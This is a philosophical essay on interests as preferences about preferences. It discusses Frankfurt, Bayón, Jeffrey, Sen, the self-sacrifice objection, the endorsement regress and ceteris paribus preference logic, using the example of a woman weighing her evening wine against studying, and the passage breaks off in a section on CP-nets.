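# Interests as Preferences about Preferences: Reasons, Plans of Life and the Learning of Human Values

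## Desires, interests and reasons: the ideas needed

In philosophy, a person's interests are whatever is good for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this kind of value from moral and aesthetic value using the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good *for* the painting. Philosophers disagree about what is good for people, and about whether something's being good for a person gives them a reason to pursue it. The metapreference account offers an answer to both questions. People want things, and they also have views about which of their wants should take priority. On this account, a person's interests belong among these views and give that person reasons to act. Juan Carlos Bayón, a Spanish philosopher of law, developed the account in *La normatividad del Derecho* (1991), a book on legal duty and reasons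 for action. Miguel Márquez (2025), in *Autonomía y racionalidad*, adopts Bayón's scheme and uses it to distinguish degrees of personal autonomy.

Suppose a woman named Marta drinks wine most evenings, says she wants to drink less, and is studying for a taxi driver's exam. What is in her interest? If drinking less is in her interest, does that give her a reason not to drink tonight? And how could anyone find out what her interests are, whether a friend, a doctor, the designer of software that learns what its users want, or Marta herself? Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A sceptic could accept that Marta would be better off drinking less but deny that she has any reason to care. Someone could also know exactly what an interest is without knowing how to find out what Marta's interests are.

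### Preferences, desires and two senses of "interest"

A preference is an attitude that ranks one thing above another, while a desire is an attitude towards a state of affairs, such as having a glass of wine tonight. Miguel Márquez uses the two words interchangeably, which is harmless for many purposes because any desire can be restated as a ranking. If Marta wants the wine, she ranks tonight with it above tonight without it. The difference matters when desires conflict. If Marta also wants a clear head for her books, she has two desires, but she has a preference between them only if she ranks one above the other.

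A person can also want something without acting on it. The philosopher John Broome, whom Miguel Márquez cites on this point, holds that to desire something is to be disposed to form an intention about it, and that the intention is closer to the act and controls it more directly. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out how little "A wants to X" conveys without a context. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Compatibilism* (2019), a course handout, he thought the statement could be true even if A feels nothing at the prospect of X, believes that he doesn't want it, wants at the same time to refrain from it, or would rather die than do it. Someone who knows only that Marta wants wine therefore can't predict much about what she will do.

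"Interest" is more confusing because it has two everyday senses. Marta may take an interest in chess, her neighbours' divorce or world peace, meaning that she pays attention to these things or cares about them, even if her own life is no better for it. But a vaccination may be in her interest even though the subject bores her. Some philosophers have argued that moral values are only a kind of interest, since people can "have an interest in world peace"; Miguel Márquez reports that Bayón suspects this argument rests on a confusion of terms. The metapreference account is a theory of what is *in* someone's interest, but it explains this through an attitude the person has, so readers can easily confuse the two senses.

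Even "in her interest" has two readings: good for her all things considered, and good for her in itself. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) describes someone who longs for a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. Eating the pie is not in his interest all things considered, because the illness would frustrate many of his other desires, such as going on a hike. But getting the pie he longs for may still be good for him in itself, apart from its effects. Similarly, Marta's doctor can consistently say that the glass of wine isn't in her interest all things considered and that getting it does her some good.

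### Frankfurt's orders of desire

Most of the vocabulary for wants about wants comes from Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Frankfurt looked to the structure of the will for what distinguishes persons from other creatures, while many philosophers had looked to the power of reasoning. Lecture notes from Pomona College give his definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves that person to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. A second-order volition is a second-order desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will.

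Frankfurt distinguishes second-order desires from second-order volitions with the example of a doctor who treats addicts. The doctor wants to feel their craving so that he can understand what they go through, but he doesn't want to take the drug. He has a second-order desire, because he wants to have the craving, but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want it to make him act.

Frankfurt compares two addicts to show what the volition adds. The unwilling addict craves the drug and wants not to crave it. He sides with the second desire but takes the drug anyway, and he can say with some sense that the force that makes him take it is not his own. The other addict has the same craving, and may also have desires that pull against it, but it never occurs to him to ask which of them he would like to prevail. Frankfurt calls such a creature a "wanton", and he counts all non-human animals,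 young children and some adults as wantons. A wanton may be clever and reason well about how to get what it wants, but it has no view about which desire should be its will.

A second-order volition is a wish that a particular desire, and no other, should move me, whether or not the wish succeeds. Accounts of Frankfurt sometimes blur this. In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters describes Sharon, a marijuana addict who wants to stop wanting the drug and enters a rehabilitation programme. He classes her wish as a volition because it is effective in changing her will. But Frankfurt's standard example of someone with a second-order volition is the unwilling addict, whose wish changes nothing.

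Marta's remark that she wants to drink less is ambiguous in this respect. She may be reporting another first-order desire, for fewer glasses, which competes with her desire for wine as a wish for an early night competes with a wish to watch a good film. A wanton could mean the same. Or she may mean that she would rather not have the craving at all. Or she may mean that when the craving conflicts with her wish to study, she wants to act on the wish to study. Only the last is a second-order volition, and if she has one and still pours the wine most evenings, she resembles the unwilling addict, perhaps in a mild form. To find out which she means, a listener would have to ask her, for instance, whether she would take a pill that removed the craving, or whether she minds giving in to it.

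Frankfurt (2005) attributes attitudes of this kind to a division within consciousness. People can detach themselves from what is going on in their minds, observe it as if from a distance, and approve or disapprove of what they notice. But second-order desires can also conflict with each other. Sharon, in Peeters's example, also has a competing second-order desire, produced by her addiction, to go on wanting marijuana, so appealing to "her second-order desires" doesn't settle the conflict. Frankfurt came to give this problem more weight. In a rereading of his work, Scanlon observes that Frankfurt first asked how an addict's first-order desires relate to his higher-order volitions. In the later articles, an agent has the will he wants when he identifies wholeheartedly with some of the higher-order elements and not with others.

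All of this belongs to a theory of persons and of free will. For Frankfurt, a person has free will when she makes her will conform to her second-order volitions, but this doesn't establish whether the outcome is good for her. An exercise in the Pomona notes is to find someone who wishes he didn't have a first-order desire but would be more free if he acted on it. A parallel case about a person's good is a man whose upbringing left him ashamed of ever wanting to rest. He wants his desire for rest never to move him to act, it never does, and he works himself to exhaustion. Bayón classes second-level attitudes as interests (with a third level above them, for values). Frankfurt's definitions don't require classing them this way, and doing so needs its own defence.

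### Reasons, words and choices

The question of whether Marta's interest gives her a reason can mean two things, because a reason can explain why a person acted or justify the act by counting in its favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. The fact that Othello believes this explains the killing. Nothing counts in favour of it, since Desdemona is faithful, and arguably even infidelity could never favour a murder. The entry also distinguishes the motivating reason, which is the consideration in the light of which the agent acts. For Othello this is the supposed infidelity itself, because when he deliberates he thinks about Desdemona and not about his own beliefs.

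Marta's case raises a puzzle about justification. An open bottle and her tiredness after a day's study may fully explain Tuesday's glass. But a theory of interests has to show that her interest in drinking less counts against the glass, even on an evening when the thought of drinking less doesn't move her. This claim is weaker than it may sound, because a reason can count in favour of an act and still be outweighed by a stronger one. Marta could have a reason to abstain and still do nothing wrong by drinking a toast at her sister's wedding.

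Accounts of justifying reasons differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers tend to regard them as facts, the sort of consideration that an informed adviser would take into account. Bayón, as Miguel Márquez presents him, reconstructs an action from the justifying reasons that the agent herself recognises. The two approaches lead to the same result as long as Marta is right about her own life. But if she believes that wine helps her memorise street names when it does the opposite, she has a reason, from her point of view, to drink before studying, while an adviser who knows the facts will say that she has none. Whether a mistaken view of one's interests can justify anything therefore depends a good deal on the approach.

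A stated preference is what a person says she prefers. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from her choices that she prefers. Marta says she would prefer to drink less, but someone who counted her empty bottles for a month would credit her with a preference for wine. She could still be sincere, and her choices are fallible evidence, just as her words are. The two findings may not even conflict. If Marta is like the unwilling addict, she is saying which desire she would like to win, while her choices show which one usually does.

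Economists have had a practical motive for focusing on choices. Heathwood recounts that A. C. Pigou, an early welfare economist, took welfare to consist of states of consciousness but needed something he could measure. He proposed using money, and saw that it could measure welfare only indirectly, through people's desires and aversions. Later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated the satisfaction of preferences, which had started as an indicator of well-being, as well-being itself. This makes well-being easier to measure, but it is a problem for someone in Marta's position if the preferences that count are the ones her purchases reveal.

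### Three kinds of theory about a person's good

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Derek Parfit made this division standard in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) still follows it. Hedonists hold that a person's good consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, so they would weigh Marta's pleasant evenings against her bad mornings and any enjoyment a career on the road might bring. Desire theorists hold that a person's good consists in getting what they want. On the standard version, as Heathwood explains, fulfilling a stronger desire brings a greater benefit, and a desire is fulfilled as soon as what the person wants comes about, even if they feel no satisfaction. Objective-list theorists hold that at least some things are good or bad for people whatever their attitudes. If health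 is on the list, it is good for Marta even if she has never cared about it.

The metapreference account belongs to the second family, since it makes Marta's good depend on what she prefers. It differs from the simplest member of that family on which preferences have authority. One way to judge a whole life, as Heathwood describes it, is to add up every fulfilled desire and subtract every frustrated one. Marta's craving then counts again each evening, and over enough evenings it might outweigh the taxi licence. Another way is to ask which whole life she most wants to lead. The two methods can give different results, because a person may prefer a life that contains less preference satisfaction. The metapreference account is closer to the second method, because if Marta wants her wish to study to prevail, the number of her cravings doesn't override that wish.

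The metapreference account shares some difficulties with other desire-based theories. Heathwood discusses John Rawls's case of a talented man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in parks and well-trimmed lawns. Many people doubt that this man's life goes well when he gets what he wants. Appealing to his preferences about his own desires doesn't obviously help, because he may have considered the matter and prefer that no other desire ever distract him from the lawns. A defender of the metapreference account must then either accept that counting grass is in the man's interest or explain what is wrong with his preference.

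## Telling an interest from a desire and from a value

The man who counts blades of grass might prefer that no other desire distract him from the lawns. The metapreference account treats this as an interest because it is a preference about his own desires. His liking for lawns would be only a desire, and a conviction that everybody ought to count grass would be a value. Bayón Mohino (1991), in *La normatividad del derecho*, devotes a chapter to each attitude and pairs desires with instrumental reasons, interests with prudential reasons, and values with moral reasons.

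### Bayón's three levels

Miguel Márquez explains the scheme with the example of a glass of wine. Someone may want the wine for its aroma, or just because they feel like it. This is a desire, a first-level attitude whose object is a state of affairs. The same person may know that wine is bad for their health and put their health ahead of that desire. Bayón calls this second-level attitude an interest, and its object is the desire itself. The person may also oppose drinking alcohol on political or ideological grounds, which is a value and belongs to the third level.

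Desires, interests and values each give a different kind of reason. If Marta wants wine and the bottle is in the kitchen, her desire gives her an instrumental reason to go to the kitchen. Instrumental reasoning takes the desire as given. In Miguel Márquez's example, someone who wants to get from Madrid to Paris as fast as possible should fly, whether they are going to see a friend or to visit the museums. Marta's interest in her health gives her a prudential reason not to drink the wine, and a principled objection to alcohol would give her a moral reason not to drink it.

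Desires can conflict even when the higher levels aren't involved. The trip to Paris may clash with a play in Madrid, and the traveller then has to rank the two. So an interest can't just be the desire that ranks higher. If Marta skips the wine because she would rather go to the cinema, one desire has outweighed another, but she need not have any view about which should outweigh the other.

Bayón separates values from interests by two conditions. In a passage Miguel Márquez quotes from page 196 of his book, Bayón holds that an agent who accepts a moral reason regards it as dominant over anyone's desires and interests. The agent also believes that everyone has this reason, whatever they want. Suppose Marta's brother drinks, enjoys it and comes to no harm. If Marta abstains for the sake of her liver and her exam, she can accept that he has no such reason, but if she abstains because she thinks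 drinking is wrong, she will think that he has a reason to stop too.

The words "whatever they happen to want" matter because some prudential advice sounds universal. Marta may believe that everyone should look after their health. If her reason is that good health serves each person's own interests, that reason wouldn't apply to someone whose interests good health didn't serve. Such advice is prudential even if it suits nearly everybody.

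Miguel Márquez writes that people can give up their interests for a principle but not the reverse. This dominance makes more sense as a claim about what the agent accepts than as a prediction about behaviour, which would be false because people often break their principles for convenience. Someone who accepts a principle and breaks it for convenience acts against her own view of which reason is stronger, and Miguel Márquez calls an act that goes against the agent's accepted values morally irrational. The prudential reason doesn't disappear. Bayón says agents will sometimes have prudential reasons to act immorally and moral reasons to act imprudently. The two kinds of reason may also favour the same act, as when a believer in non-violence takes a job she wants at an aid organisation.

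Bayón argues that values are not just interests that everyone shares. Bayón's reason is that everyone's interests are better served if all are moral than if all are prudent, but each person always serves their own interests better by being prudent. Suppose Marta passes her exam and joins a taxi rank. The drivers all do better if everyone waits their turn than if everyone jumps the queue. But any one driver earns more by jumping it, whatever the others do, as long as nobody punishes her. So a driver who consults only her own interests will not arrive at the rule that everyone should wait.

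A principle counts as a value in this scheme if the agent regards it as binding on everyone, whether or not it is correct, so a fanatic's principles qualify. Miguel Márquez sets aside the dispute over whether moral values exist independently of what people think. This is reasonable for sorting a person's attitudes, but it means that the third level describes only what Marta believes about everyone's reasons, not what those reasons are.

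### Preferring a preference

The symbol ≻ stands for "is better than", so a preference for A over B is written A ≻ B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers commonly take the things compared to be states of the world, which they represent by sentences or propositions, while economists commonly think of bundles of goods. The difference matters for preferences about preferences, because a preference can be described in a sentence but can't be part of a bundle of goods.

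The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey made use of this in "Preference among Preferences", a paper that appeared in The Journal of Philosophy (1974). Let W be the proposition that Marta drinks wine tonight and N the proposition that she drinks none. In Jeffrey's manner, her situation looks like this:

W ≻ N

(N ≻ W) ≻ (W ≻ N)

The upper line means that Marta prefers wine to none. The lower line means that she would rather have the opposite preference. The lines don't contradict each other, because the upper one compares two evenings and the lower one compares two states of Marta's mind.

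It is less obvious that a rational person could have both preferences, but Jeffrey's own theory of decision provides a way to check. In that theory the desirability of a proposition is an average over the different ways in which it might be true, weighted by how probable each of them is. Suppose that Marta isn't quite sure of her own mind and sees four possible evenings, with these invented figures:

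| Evening | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers wine and drinks it | 0.81 | 10 |
| She prefers wine and abstains | 0.09 | 4 |
| She prefers none and abstains | 0.09 | 12 |
| She prefers none and drinks anyway | 0.01 | 5 |

The desirability of drinking wine is (0.81 × 10 + 0.01 × 5) / 0.82, or about 9.9. The desirability of drinking none is (0.09 × 4 + 0.09 × 12) / 0.18, or 8. So Marta prefers wine. The desirability of preferring wine is (0.81 × 10 + 0.09 × 4) / 0.9, or 9.4, and the desirability of preferring none is (0.09 × 12 + 0.01 × 5) / 0.1, or 11.3. So she prefers wine and, at the same time, prefers to prefer none.

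This result depends on giving the preference some importance of its own. Suppose instead that only the drink matters, so that any evening with wine is worth 10 and any evening without it is worth 8. Preferring wine is then worth 9.8, because it usually leads to wine, and preferring none is worth 8.2. Marta would have to be glad of her taste for wine. A second-order preference that opposes a first-order one must therefore depend on something besides tonight's drink. Marta might want relief from the craving, or more respect for herself. She might also be thinking of other evenings, since one glass does her little harm but a lasting preference for wine leads to hundreds.

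Jeffrey's notation doesn't show which of these it is. If an eccentric offered Marta a thousand euros to lose her taste for wine, she could satisfy both lines without caring about drinking less. Most people would say she had an interest in the money. The notation also doesn't distinguish between Marta having no craving and her having a craving but a stronger wish to resist it, because N ≻ W gives only her overall ranking of the two evenings. Frankfurt's distinction between wanting to lose a desire and wanting it not to prevail requires a more detailed description.

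### Ranking whole rankings

The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen came to higher-order preferences through a criticism of economics. In a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes, he objects that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe his actual choices. He adds that someone who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

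Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, traces part of the trouble to how economists define a person's utility, as a number that is higher for whatever his choices show he prefers. Anyone who chooses consistently then appears to maximise his own utility, whether he is an egoist or "a raving altruist". Sen calls this "definitional egoism". It does not show that people are selfish, because the definitions would give the same result however they behaved.

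Sen (1974), in *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, and again in the 1977 article, proposed giving a person several rankings and then ranking the rankings. He called the result a metaranking. Suppose that Marta has three ways to spend the evening: drinking wine, studying, or sitting with a sick neighbour. Three rankings of these options might look like this:

| Ranking | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
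| By her welfare | Study | Wine | Neighbour |
| By her actual choices | Wine | Study | Neighbour |
| By her moral principles | Neighbour | Study | Wine |

No single ordering can represent Marta's principles, her welfare and her actual choices. A moral metaranking would put the ranking by her principles at the top. It could put the ranking by welfare second, because that ranking agrees with her principles that studying is better than wine. The ranking by actual choices could come last, because it disagrees with her principles about every pair. The moral ranking alone shows which evening is best, whereas the metaranking also implies that Marta would improve morally if she began to choose by her own welfare, even if she never visited the neighbour. A prudential metaranking of the same three rankings would put welfare at the top.

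A metaranking doesn't have to be complete. Marta needs a view only about the few rankings that matter to her. Three options allow six rankings without ties, which can themselves be ordered in 720 ways, and few people have a settled view on all six.

*A Volta de Ulisses* (Bianchi and Muramatsu, 2005) reports that Sen thought metarankings could describe a set of political priorities, a system of class interests or the conflicts that go with addiction, as well as morality. Bianchi and Muramatsu think that his attempt to formalise the proposal doesn't entirely succeed, and that he says little about how a metaranking comes to determine what a person does. Marta, for example, could rank her welfare ordering above the ordering she chooses by, and go on choosing exactly as before.

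### Three meanings of one word

"Metapreference" has three meanings. It can mean a preference about a preference, as in Jeffrey's lower line, or a ranking of whole rankings, as in Sen's metaranking. It can also mean something that dominates interests in a conflict, as when Miguel Márquez writes that moral reasons operate as metapreferences with respect to interests. Writers often conflate these meanings. Bianchi and Muramatsu, for example, treat metarankings, second-order preferences and metapreferences as names for one concept.

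They are different concepts, because a person can have any of them without the others. A mother's preference for her child's safety may dominate everything else she wants, but it is about the child, not about her own preferences. Frankfurt's doctor, who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand it, has a desire about a desire, but it needn't dominate anything, since he might give it up at the first inconvenience. Marta's sister could rank Marta's three orderings by how moral they are, which would be a ranking of rankings but would not give Marta any new attitude.

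Bianchi and Muramatsu adapt a model of dominance from the economist Juan Moldau. In this model, a person judges her options by several criteria, such as material self-interest and a sense of community, ranked by importance. The most important criterion decides, and the next one counts only if there is a tie. No amount of success on a lower criterion makes up for a loss on a higher one. If health comes first for Marta, the healthier evening ranks higher however good the wine is, and taste decides only between equally healthy evenings.

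This would rule out even a toast at her sister's wedding if the toast harmed her health at all. The model avoids this rigidity by letting the order of the criteria vary with the situation, so that family might come first at a wedding and health on an ordinary day. But then we need to explain why the order changes, which is a large part of what a theory of interests was supposed to explain.

The ambiguity also affects Bayón's scheme. Interests, his second level, sit above desires because they are about desires, but values, his third level, sit above interests because they dominate interests and apply to everyone. The principle "nobody should drink alcohol", for example, is about drinking, not about anyone's interests or desires. The step from desires to interests therefore differs in kind from the step from interests to values, and an argument that works for one may fail for the other.

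### Are interests one thing or two?

Bayón describes interests in two ways. On page 70, in the passage that Miguel Márquez cites, interests are attitudes towards desires. On page 105, an interest rests on several desires that form a complex structure, such as a plan of life. The first passage is in a section on the stratification of preferences in the chapter on desires, and the second is in the chapter on interests.

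Bayón's two descriptions pick out different things, because the attitude and the structure can each exist without the other. Marta might hate her craving for wine and wish it gone even if she had no worries about her health and no exam to study for. A man might want a taxi licence, want to pass the exam because he wants the licence, and want to study tonight because he wants to pass. Each of his desires is for a state of affairs, so one of Frankfurt's wantons, who never asks which of his desires should move him, could have all of them and pursue them efficiently.

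One could combine the attitude and the structure by defining an interest as a preference about one's desires, held because of how those desires fit together over time. Marta, for example, wants her wish to study to prevail because studying leads to the licence, which is central to the life she wants. Miguel Márquez comes close to this when she writes that ranking some desires above others doesn't make them interests unless they also cohere to some degree.

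The combined definition fits Marta's studying well but gives awkward results in other cases. If Marta hates a craving that has nothing to do with her plans, getting rid of it still seems good for her, but the definition doesn't count this as an interest. It also implies that the efficient wanton has no interests, though stealing his textbooks would surely harm him. Newborns are a harder case because being fed is plainly in their interest, though they have neither preferences about desires nor a plan of life. The metapreference account must therefore either apply only to people who can reflect on their desires or add a separate theory for everyone else.

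For people who can reflect, it seems best to separate the attitude (a reflective preference) from the structure (a long-term plan) and to ask in each case which one is supposed to make something good for the person. If a person's reflective preferences conflict with her long-term plan, she has a real problem, and the combined definition would hide it.

### Self-sacrifice

People sometimes act against their own interests for someone else's sake, and a theory of interests ought to allow for this. The philosopher Mark Overvold argued in 1980 that desire theories can't. *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood 2011) sets out the argument. An act of self-sacrifice has to be voluntary and informed, and it has to leave the agent worse off than some alternative would have. According to the argument, a voluntary act is what the agent most wants to do. If the act is also informed, a theory that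 identifies a person's good with what he most wants when informed implies that the act is best for him. It therefore can't leave him worse off, so self-sacrifice is impossible by definition.

Overvold's example is a father who wants more than anything that his four sons attend an expensive college. He isn't rich, but he has a huge life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. His sons go to college and lead happy lives. Heathwood adds that when the father chose, he knew that if he lived he would have spells of guilt about the college, get over them and lead a long and satisfying life. The father has clearly sacrificed himself, but a theory that ranks possible lives by a person's informed preferences implies that he did what was best for himself.

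Heathwood replies that a desire theory can instead compare the balance of satisfied over frustrated desires within each life. The longer life contains decades of satisfied desires, which can easily outweigh the guilt. So the longer life is better for the father, and he makes a sacrifice when he chooses the shorter one, even though he prefers it.

Heathwood rejects the possible objection that a fully informed person would always prefer the life with the better balance. He points out that people put off going to the dentist even when they are vividly aware that they will regret it. He also imagines a good Samaritan whom an evil genius offers two lives. In one, she lives in luxury and wants nothing else, while everyone else is miserable. In the other, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes, although she will no longer care whether they do. She chooses to toil, even though she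 knows that the life of luxury would satisfy far more of her desires.

Heathwood's reply convincingly defends the theory he has in mind, but it does little to help the metapreference account. That account was attractive because Marta's cravings didn't prevail merely by being numerous. If the account adopts Heathwood's way of counting, every craving counts again, and if it doesn't, Overvold's objection applies in full. The father presumably wants his concern for his sons to prevail over his wish to go on living. This is a preference about his desires, so on the simplest version of the account his death was in his interest.

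Bayón's third level offers another solution, because an agent can give up an interest for a value. It fits another of Heathwood's examples, in which Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday night but volunteers at a soup kitchen because she feels that it is the right thing to do. If Alice thinks that anyone in her position would have this reason, she is acting on a value and may well be giving up something that was in her interest. Sen calls this commitment. In a definition that Bianchi and Muramatsu quote, it means choosing an act that one believes will bring one less welfare than an alternative. Sen adds that a person who chooses this way out of a sense of duty acts from duty itself and not just to avoid remorse.

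Alice's case is harder to explain on Heathwood's own theory. A critic could argue that Alice stays at the soup kitchen because she wants to be there more than she wants to dance, so she satisfies more desire by staying and sacrifices nothing. Heathwood points out that the critic should instead consider the desires she would have had if she had gone dancing. She might have had new desires for the music and the company, and satisfied them. If the critic stipulates that she would have spent the whole night wishing she were at the soup kitchen, it's no longer obvious that she gave anything up by staying there.

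The father is a harder case for Bayón than Alice is. Bayón defines a value as a preference that the agent takes to bind everyone. The father needn't believe that every parent of modest means should die to pay for college, and he might be horrified if his neighbour did it. He acts from love for his own sons. His preference is therefore not a value by this definition, but it counts as an interest because it is a settled preference about which of his desires should prevail. Bayón's distinction has no separate category for attachments that are neither self-interested nor universal, which motivate many of the sacrifices people make for their families.

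Defenders of the account could repair it by following Overvold, who counts only desires that in some way involve the person who has them. Heathwood objects that this excludes too much. If a fan wants most of all for her team to win tonight, and it does, the evening has surely gone well for her in at least that respect. Defenders could also widen the third level to include personal attachments, but universality would then no longer distinguish interests from values.

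A more promising repair is to count the higher-order preferences a person would have at different times. In the longer life, the father would have come to want his guilt to fade and his new projects to prevail, and these preferences are also his. This accepts Heathwood's point that future desires matter but still gives reflective preferences priority over cravings. It would also help with another of his objections, that because people's attitudes to their own lives change, a theory based on the attitude of the moment implies that the same life is good overall at one time and bad at another. However, what a person now prefers on reflection would no longer settle what is in her interest.

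### Who endorses the endorser?

If Marta's wish to study has authority because she endorses it, what gives the endorsement authority? Miguel Márquez reports that the philosopher John Christman raises this problem against the view, which Gerald Dworkin defended, that people act autonomously when they have reflected on their preferences and adopted them as their own. Christman argues that the act of adopting a preference must itself be autonomous. It would then need an endorsement from a higher level, which would need another, and if autonomy requires the whole series, nobody is autonomous.

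If a second-order preference can overrule a desire, a third-order preference could presumably overrule the second-order one, and so on. Until the series stops, it's unclear which preference determines the person's interest.

Bayón argues that three levels are enough. As Miguel Márquez explains Bayón's reasoning, anything put forward as overriding a moral value would have to be another moral value. The two would then conflict within the third level, and the agent would reflect, settle on one and discard the other.

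This works if a higher level is one that dominates the level below and nothing dominates morality, but not if a higher level consists of attitudes about the level below. Marta might object to alcohol on principle and also wish she were less strict, because her strictness spoils family dinners. Her wish is about one of her values, but it isn't a moral value. Bayón's answer also doesn't solve Christman's problem. If a cult had brainwashed Marta into objecting to alcohol, that value might have nothing above it, but it would hardly be autonomous. And if a person has no moral view on the matter, the third level is empty and can't end the series.

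Miguel Márquez offers a better suggestion of her own, that a choice is autonomous if the person makes it freely, without coercion or manipulation, among adequate options and in a suitable social setting. Because these conditions are facts about how the choice came about rather than further preferences, nobody has to endorse them and the regress doesn't start. Dworkin later moved in a similar direction. He came to think that what matters is the capacity to ask whether to identify with one's reasons for acting or reject them, and a person can have this capacity without using it at every level. The remaining difficulty is to say what counts as manipulation, since every preference has causes outside the person who has it.

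In his 1971 paper, Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one of her first-order desires. He argued that this commitment carries through all the higher orders and leaves no question about them open. He later compared this to checking a sum. Someone can stop once she has done the calculation twice, got the same answer and sees no reason for doubt, because she expects another check to give the same result. If Marta has thought about whether she wants her wish to study to prevail and has no doubts left, she doesn't need a fourth-order preference to confirm it.

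This explains well how people stop without stopping arbitrarily. As an answer to Christman, it fails at the same point as Bayón's, because a brainwashed person can be as decisive as anyone and may have fewer doubts. Theories of autonomy therefore need conditions on a preference's history, like those Miguel Márquez proposes.

Frankfurt's answer is more useful to a theory of interests. Marta has a limited number of attitudes, and after two or three levels she probably has no further view. If the views she does have agree, they determine which desire she sides with, and the account can identify her believed interest without going through infinitely many levels. Siding with a desire may not give her a reason to act on it, though, because a decisive commitment can be foolish.

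## Stating a preference with its "other things being equal" clause

People usually state their interests as general preferences. Suppose Marta tells her sister, "I prefer not to drink," and a month later drinks a toast at her sister's wedding. Few people would conclude that she had been wrong about herself, because she meant her statement with an unspoken clause, "other things being equal" (*ceteris paribus*). Without that clause, she would be saying that every evening without wine is better than every evening with it, and she would have to prefer a sober evening with a toothache to a glass of wine among friends.

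Sven Ove Hansson (2001), in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, recalls telling his wife that a round table would be better for their living room than a square one. He meant better than a square table of similar height, wood, finish and price. A round table that cost ten times as much would not have proved him wrong. In a passage from an earlier paper, which Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) quote in *CP-nets*, Hansson says that most of the preferences people express are like this.

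### Comparing like with like

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright built the clause into his system in *The Logic of Preference* (1963). Van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2009), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, explain his principle with the case of someone who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella. Take any condition that this preference doesn't mention, such as having one's boots. The person must prefer the raincoat with boots to the umbrella with boots, and the raincoat without boots to the umbrella without boots. Let p and q stand for the two alternatives, r for the unmentioned condition, ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". The principle is then:

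p ≻ q if and only if (p ∧ r) ≻ (q ∧ r) and (p ∧ ¬r) ≻ (q ∧ ¬r)

A person who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella, other things being equal, may still prefer the umbrella with boots to the raincoat without them. That comparison changes two things at once, and dry feet may matter more to the person than the choice between a raincoat and an umbrella.

A preference of this kind is narrower than it seems, because it compares only situations that are otherwise the same. But it is also demanding, because it has to hold whatever those other conditions are. If someone prefers the raincoat when he isn't wearing boots but the umbrella when he is, he doesn't prefer the raincoat in von Wright's sense, because his preference depends on the boots.

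It can also be unclear which alternatives a preference compares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of preferring a dog to a cat. This may mean preferring a dog and no cat to a cat and no dog, but someone who already has a cat may mean that she would rather have both animals than just the cat. Von Wright always takes a preference for p over q to compare p without q to q without p. Van Benthem and colleagues don't accept this as a general law of preference. The problem doesn't arise for Marta, since she can't both drink and not drink tonight.

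Von Wright gave rules for rewriting statements of preference but said little about what makes such a statement true. Van Benthem and colleagues fill this gap. They start with a set of possible situations, ranked from worse to better, and a list of conditions to hold equal, which they call Γ (gamma). In their account, a person prefers p to q relative to Γ when the following is true:

Any situation s in which p holds is better than any situation t in which q holds, if s and t agree on every condition in Γ.

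Two situations agree on a condition if it is true in both or false in both. If Γ is empty, every pair of situations agrees, and Marta's preference becomes the implausible claim that she prefers a sober evening with a toothache to any evening with wine. Adding "Marta has a toothache" to Γ removes the comparisons between evenings with a toothache and evenings without one. In general, a longer list leaves fewer pairs to compare and so makes the claim weaker.

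Writing out the list also prevents a mistake in reasoning. Suppose Marta's sister prefers wine to beer, and beer to water, given the same company. Then she prefers wine to water given the same company, but she might still prefer water with her friends to wine alone. Van Benthem and colleagues show that preferring A to B and B to C may not imply preferring A to C if the list changes between the two comparisons.

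### All else equal and all else normal

People also use "ceteris paribus" to mean "all else being normal". In an example from van Benthem and colleagues, someone prefers red wine to white unless she is eating fish. Her rule covers only normal meals, so it leaves open which wine she prefers with fish.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes a man who generally prefers red wine to white, but not if the red is poisonous and the white isn't. This exception is compatible with his preferring red, all else being equal, because the two glasses differ in more than their colour. When the diner prefers white with fish, everything else can be equal, because the same fish is on the plate whichever wine she chooses. So if the food is on the list of conditions, her preference for white with fish refutes the claim that she prefers red, all else being equal, but not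 the claim that she prefers red, all else being normal.

Marta could defend her toast by arguing that other things weren't equal, because refusing would have hurt her sister, or that weddings aren't normal evenings. To see how these defences differ, suppose a waiter had quietly offered her an alcohol-free sparkling wine that nobody could tell from the real one, so that her sister would have been happy either way. If Marta would have preferred it, her general preference for not drinking held even at the wedding. If she would still have preferred the champagne, she has no general preference for not drinking, other things being equal. She can truthfully claim only that she prefers not to drink on ordinary days.

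### Marta's evenings as a network

If Marta's preference about wine depends on the occasion, saying how would be more informative. Boutilier and colleagues developed the conditional preference network, or CP-net, to describe preferences like this. A person lists the features of an outcome that she cares about. For each feature, she names the other features that affect her preference about it, called its parents. She then ranks the feature's possible values for each combination of its parents' values, all else being equal.

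Suppose that Marta describes her evenings by two features, company and drink:

| Feature | When | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Always | Company ≻ alone |
| Drink | In company | Wine ≻ none |
| Drink | Alone | None ≻ wine |

Company is the parent of drink, because her preference about wine depends on whether she has company. Each row allows us to compare evenings that differ in only one feature:

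1. In company she prefers wine, so company and wine ≻ company and none.
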